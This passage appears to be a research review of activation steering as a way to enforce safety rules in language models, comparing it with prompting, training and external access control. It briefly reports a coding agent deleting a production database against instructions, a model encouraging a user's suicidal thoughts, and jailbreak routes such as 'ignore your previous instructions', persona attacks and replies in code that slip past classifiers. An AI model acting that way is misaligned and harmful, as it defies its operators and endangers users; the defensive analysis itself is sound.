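For length, they varied the strength by hand, because length is a matter of degree, unlike valid JSON. For rules about particular words, they started with the strength given by the formula above and then searched nearby values. They also combined format and length vectors in the same reply, and applied vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models to the base versions, where the transferred vectors sometimes worked better than the base models' own.

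Stolfo and colleagues converted their vectors into word scores with the model's output matrix to see what each one contained. The JSON vector gave high scores to opening curly brackets. The vector for "answer in Urdu" gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan", so a larger multiplier might change the subject of a reply as well as its language. They checked the replies by having GPT-4o answer five yes-or-no questions about how well each one dealt with the original request. This would catch a reply that drifted off topic, but not a loss of refusals like the one Xiong and colleagues found with their JSON vector.

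### AxBench and the methods that came after it

AxBench (2025) is the benchmark most often cited against steering. The model has to answer an ordinary request while expressing a concept, such as Shakespeare. A judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and writing fluently, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Simple prompting beat every steering method in the original comparison, and difference-of-means vectors did poorly.

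Researchers have since narrowed the gap, mostly by training steering methods instead of relying on averages. RePS trains a single steering vector for each concept. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a vector from a description of the concept. FLAS also starts from a description, but moves the activation along a learned path in several steps. *DIAL* collects scores for these methods on Gemma 2 9B, including some scores from earlier papers. LoRA, in the third row, is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.

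| Method | AxBench's 500 concepts | Held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.191 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | – |
| LoRA | 0.602 | – |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.892 | – |
| FLAS | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| HyperSteer | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| DIAL, α = 2 | 1.059 | 1.036 |
| Prompting | 1.049 | 1.060 |
| Prompting and DIAL, α = 1 | 1.198 | 1.218 |

The second and fourth rows support Hewitt's argument. Both methods steer with one vector per concept, but the trained vector scores nearly three times as high as the averaged one. Most of the evidence on safety rules comes from difference-of-means vectors, so it may understate what steering could do.

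The best steering methods now roughly match prompting. HyperSteer and DIAL score slightly higher than prompting on the main list of concepts and lower on held-out concepts, though HyperSteer used its own held-out list, so its figure there isn't strictly comparable. But these methods lack some of the simplicity that made steering attractive. A difference-of-means vector takes minutes to make, whereas training took about 102 GPU-hours for HyperSteer, 19 for FLAS and 4 for DIAL. Once trained, each of these three covers any concept that a user can describe.

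It is unclear how far AxBench's results apply to safety. In AxBench, every reply is supposed to include extra content, whereas a refusal rule should leave most replies unchanged. The benchmark also doesn't include users trying to get around the concept. LoRA's low score is a poor guide to what safety training achieves, because it reflects training on one concept at a time, which is very different from the training that makes a chat model refuse.

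### Training a model to follow a rule more or less strictly

A multiplier is supposed to let a developer choose how strictly a model follows a rule, but ordinary vectors come from examples that either keep the rule or break it, with nothing in between. DIAL trains on intermediate levels, which it gets by comparing the model with itself. Let p(z) be the probability of the next token z when the model sees only the request, and q(z) the probability when it also sees the rule. The target at level α is

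p_α(z) ∝ p(z)^(1−α) × q(z)^α

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At α = 1 the model behaves as if the rule were in the prompt. Below 1 the rule counts for less, and above 1 the formula exaggerates its effect. Suppose the model refuses a request 10% of the time without the rule and 60% with it, and treat refusing and answering as two tokens. Then it refuses 29% of the time at α = 0.5 and 95% at α = 2.

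This has the same form as the equation that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for ordinary steering, with log q(z) − log p(z) in place of M(z). M is an average over the examples used to build the vector, and the averaging removes the rule's exceptions. Here, log q(z) − log p(z) is calculated separately for each request, with the rule in the model's context. If the rule exempts verified safety officers and the user is one, q should be close to p, and even α = 2 should change little. That depends on the model interpreting the exception correctly, and DIAL's experiments didn't test rules with exceptions like this.

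Running the model twice for every token, a technique called classifier-free guidance, produces these targets directly but is slow. DIAL instead trains a small add-on network to imitate them in a single run. At each token this network looks at the current activation, the text of the rule and the 16 previous activations, and produces a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ. The edit is

h ← h + max(0, τ(α) − h · u) × u

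followed by an adjustment of the vector's length. A token already past the threshold gets no push. The developer's α no longer multiplies anything: it is an input to the network, which has learned what threshold each level requires. Training covers levels from 0.5 to 2, because the doubled-up model itself starts to lose coherence beyond 2.

The scale works fairly smoothly. Between α = 0.5 and α = 2, the concept score on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale rose from 0.20 to 1.42. Asking for a level in the prompt ("follow this at strength 1.5", in effect) did not give the same control. On checkable instructions, these are the percentages of 541 IFEval prompts for which each model satisfied every instruction:

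| Model | No instruction | Prompting | DIAL alone, α = 2 | Prompting and DIAL, α = 0.5 | Prompting and DIAL, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 77.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 72.3 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 73.6 | 47.5 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.0 | 61.7 | 43.3 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8 | 83.4 | 57.1 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5 | 53.4 | 40.9 | 58.0 | 66.4 |

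DIAL alone does far better than the 30% that Stolfo and colleagues reached without the written rule, but the two tests use different prompts and scoring, and DIAL's training included all 25 of IFEval's instruction types. DIAL alone still does much worse than putting the written rule in the prompt.

The last two columns show that too large a multiplier can make a model worse at following instructions. At α = 0.5, adding DIAL to the prompt helped five of the six models a little and left Qwen about the same. At α = 2, Ministral gained another 8 points, but Qwen, Llama and LFM2.5 scored lower than with plain prompting. With 541 prompts, a two-point drop in any one model could be noise. Qwen got worse at following instructions about the whole reply, such as its length, but better at following instructions about particular words.

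Steering has an advantage over prompting in long conversations that doesn't appear in single replies. An instruction given once at the start tends to have less effect as the conversation grows, whereas the add-on network acts on every new token. The network also slows the model only slightly. On common serving software, Gemma with DIAL kept 96 to 99% of its normal throughput, compared with 41 to 86% for running the model twice.

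### Steering during training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are difference-of-means vectors for character traits. A developer describes a trait in plain language, and an automated procedure generates the examples, computes the vector and finds the layer where it steers best. Subtracting the vector after training is ordinary steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, also describes adding the vector of an unwanted trait during training.

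Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations that happen to be sycophantic. The model starts at position 1 along the sycophancy direction, and training on this data would move it to 5. If the company adds a vector that moves the model by 4 during training, the model already matches the data's sycophancy, so training doesn't need to change the weights to make it more sycophantic. After training, the company removes the vector and the model returns to 1. Users then get a model that runs without steering.

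The multiplier still matters in this scheme, but an error has different consequences. By the same arithmetic, training with a vector worth 6 would shift the weights by −2, making the finished model less agreeable than the original. A vector worth 2 would leave half of the shift in place. For a refusal rule, the equivalent would be adding a vector against refusal while fine-tuning on data that weakens refusal. That should protect refusals the model already makes, but it couldn't teach a new rule.

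Training a rule into a model also has weaknesses that can be hard to see. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who judged such a model only by its answers would have thought the training had worked.

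### What developers report about their own use

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), working mainly with Anthropic researchers, looked for the direction that keeps a chat model in its usual role. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. To get the axis, they subtracted the average activation over these roles from the average for the model's default behaviour.

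Models tend to drift away from the assistant end of the axis in certain conversations, especially when users are in emotional distress or press the model to reflect on its own nature. Coding and how-to questions keep models near that end. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues used a form of clamping called activation capping instead of adding the axis as a constant vector. It moves an activation only if its position on the axis is outside the normal range, and then only to the edge of that range. This is the same edit as DIAL's, except that the direction and the threshold are fixed. The developer chooses a boundary instead of a multiplier, and can derive it from ordinary conversations. In the distressed user's conversation, capping prevented the harmful replies. Across their tests, it reduced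 harmful and bizarre responses, including those that attackers provoked by assigning the model a persona, without lowering the model's capabilities.

The models here are much larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models used for most results on refusal, which makes this some of the better evidence that steering is worth using. However, the evidence concerns a model's general behavior, and a model can stay in character as a helpful assistant while breaking a specific rule, such as one against disclosing a colleague's salary.

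Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, tried to get steering vectors without any examples. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so it already acts as a steering vector whose multiplier the model computes at each token. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote, and steered with their output vectors. In open models, these worked about as well as trained methods. The same neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

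A developer could find a candidate vector for a safety rule in minutes and know roughly what it does. But taking the vector out of its neuron and adding it everywhere discards the part of the neuron that determined when the vector applied, so the developer again has to choose a multiplier and a condition for applying it.

None of these reports describes a developer using a steering vector to enforce a safety rule in a public product. Neuronpedia lets anyone steer a range of open models at an adjustable strength, but it is a research tool. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes what Anthropic's interpretability team is working on. The safety applications it names, monitoring models for misalignment not stated in their output and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, both involve reading activations rather than changing them.

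A developer might steer a product without announcing it. If developers are avoiding steering, the likelier reasons seem to be its side effects on other safety behaviour and the fact that they can already train their models. The extra computation is unlikely to be the reason, given DIAL's throughput. A company that rents a model through an online service can't steer it, because it can't access the activations. It can only write prompts and check inputs and outputs.

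### Guidance and enforcement

To help decide which method should enforce each rule, *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies rules by how precisely they can be defined, and enforcement mechanisms by whether they come with a guarantee. A database that checks a user's permissions before returning a record is hard enforcement, because the same request always gets the same decision. Anything that relies on a language model's output is soft enforcement, because it works only some of the time.

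Baracaldo mainly objects to precise rules with soft enforcement. She calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when developers write a rule into the prompt and hope the model follows it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database after receiving clear instructions not to change anything. Denying the agent permission to delete would have prevented this regardless of the model's output. Baracaldo accepts rules in the prompt as guidance, as long as nobody mistakes them for enforcement.

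She considers activation steering a soft method, reasonable for rules that nobody can define exactly. Her example is sycophancy, which no program can test for the way it can test for a social security number, so a method that reduces it some of the time is the best available. She calls such methods promising but wants more study of their side effects.

Ordinary software can precisely enforce one of the two rules used as examples here, but not the other. A company's login system and database can determine whether a member of staff may see a salary record. If the model never receives the record, no prompt can extract it, and the choice of α doesn't matter. This is a much better safeguard than the access-control anchors of Zhang and colleagues, which left a violation rate of about 1% at their default setting. The rule against helping with dangerous requests is harder to enforce this way. A list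 of forbidden words would block all text containing "nerve agent", including history essays, and would miss dangerous requests that avoid the term.

For rules of the second kind, a vector has two properties that a prompt lacks. A user can't remove it by writing "ignore your previous instructions", and it doesn't fade as the conversation gets longer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it more resistant to jailbreaks, including attacks spread over several turns. Steering also lowered the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the protection reduced performance for every user.

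Prompting can also reduce a model's general performance. The cautious prompt that Stickland and colleagues tried on Llama 2 lowered its MT-Bench score more than their strongest steering did. Developers should compare prompting and steering at the same over-refusal rate, but few studies do this.

Steering and prompting both act on the same model, so combining them doesn't provide two independent defences. Baracaldo compares a language model to a doughnut whose hole stands for jailbreaks and random errors. Training can shrink the hole, but the model remains one layer of protection however well a developer trains or instructs it. A second layer has to be separate from the model, such as a permission check or a classifier that reads the replies.

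The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a steered model answers 20% of disguised harmful requests and an external classifier misses 10% of harmful replies. If the failures are unrelated, 2% of the requests succeed. If the classifier misses only replies that the model was willing to give, the figure could be as high as 10%. A reply written in code or in an obscure language might well get past both, so the developer has to measure the two layers together.

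An outside check also changes which multiplier makes sense. A developer who relies on the vector alone must raise α until the hardest attacks fail, and the sweeps suggest that the model will start refusing harmless requests too. With a classifier behind the model, a smaller α could be enough. In the example above, halving the classifier's miss rate to 5% would let the model answer 40% of the disguised requests with the same 2% getting through overall, again assuming that the failures are unrelated. The classifier also has false alarms, so the smaller α helps only if the classifier turns away fewer harmless users than the extra steering would have. None of the studies compared here tests this trade-off directly.
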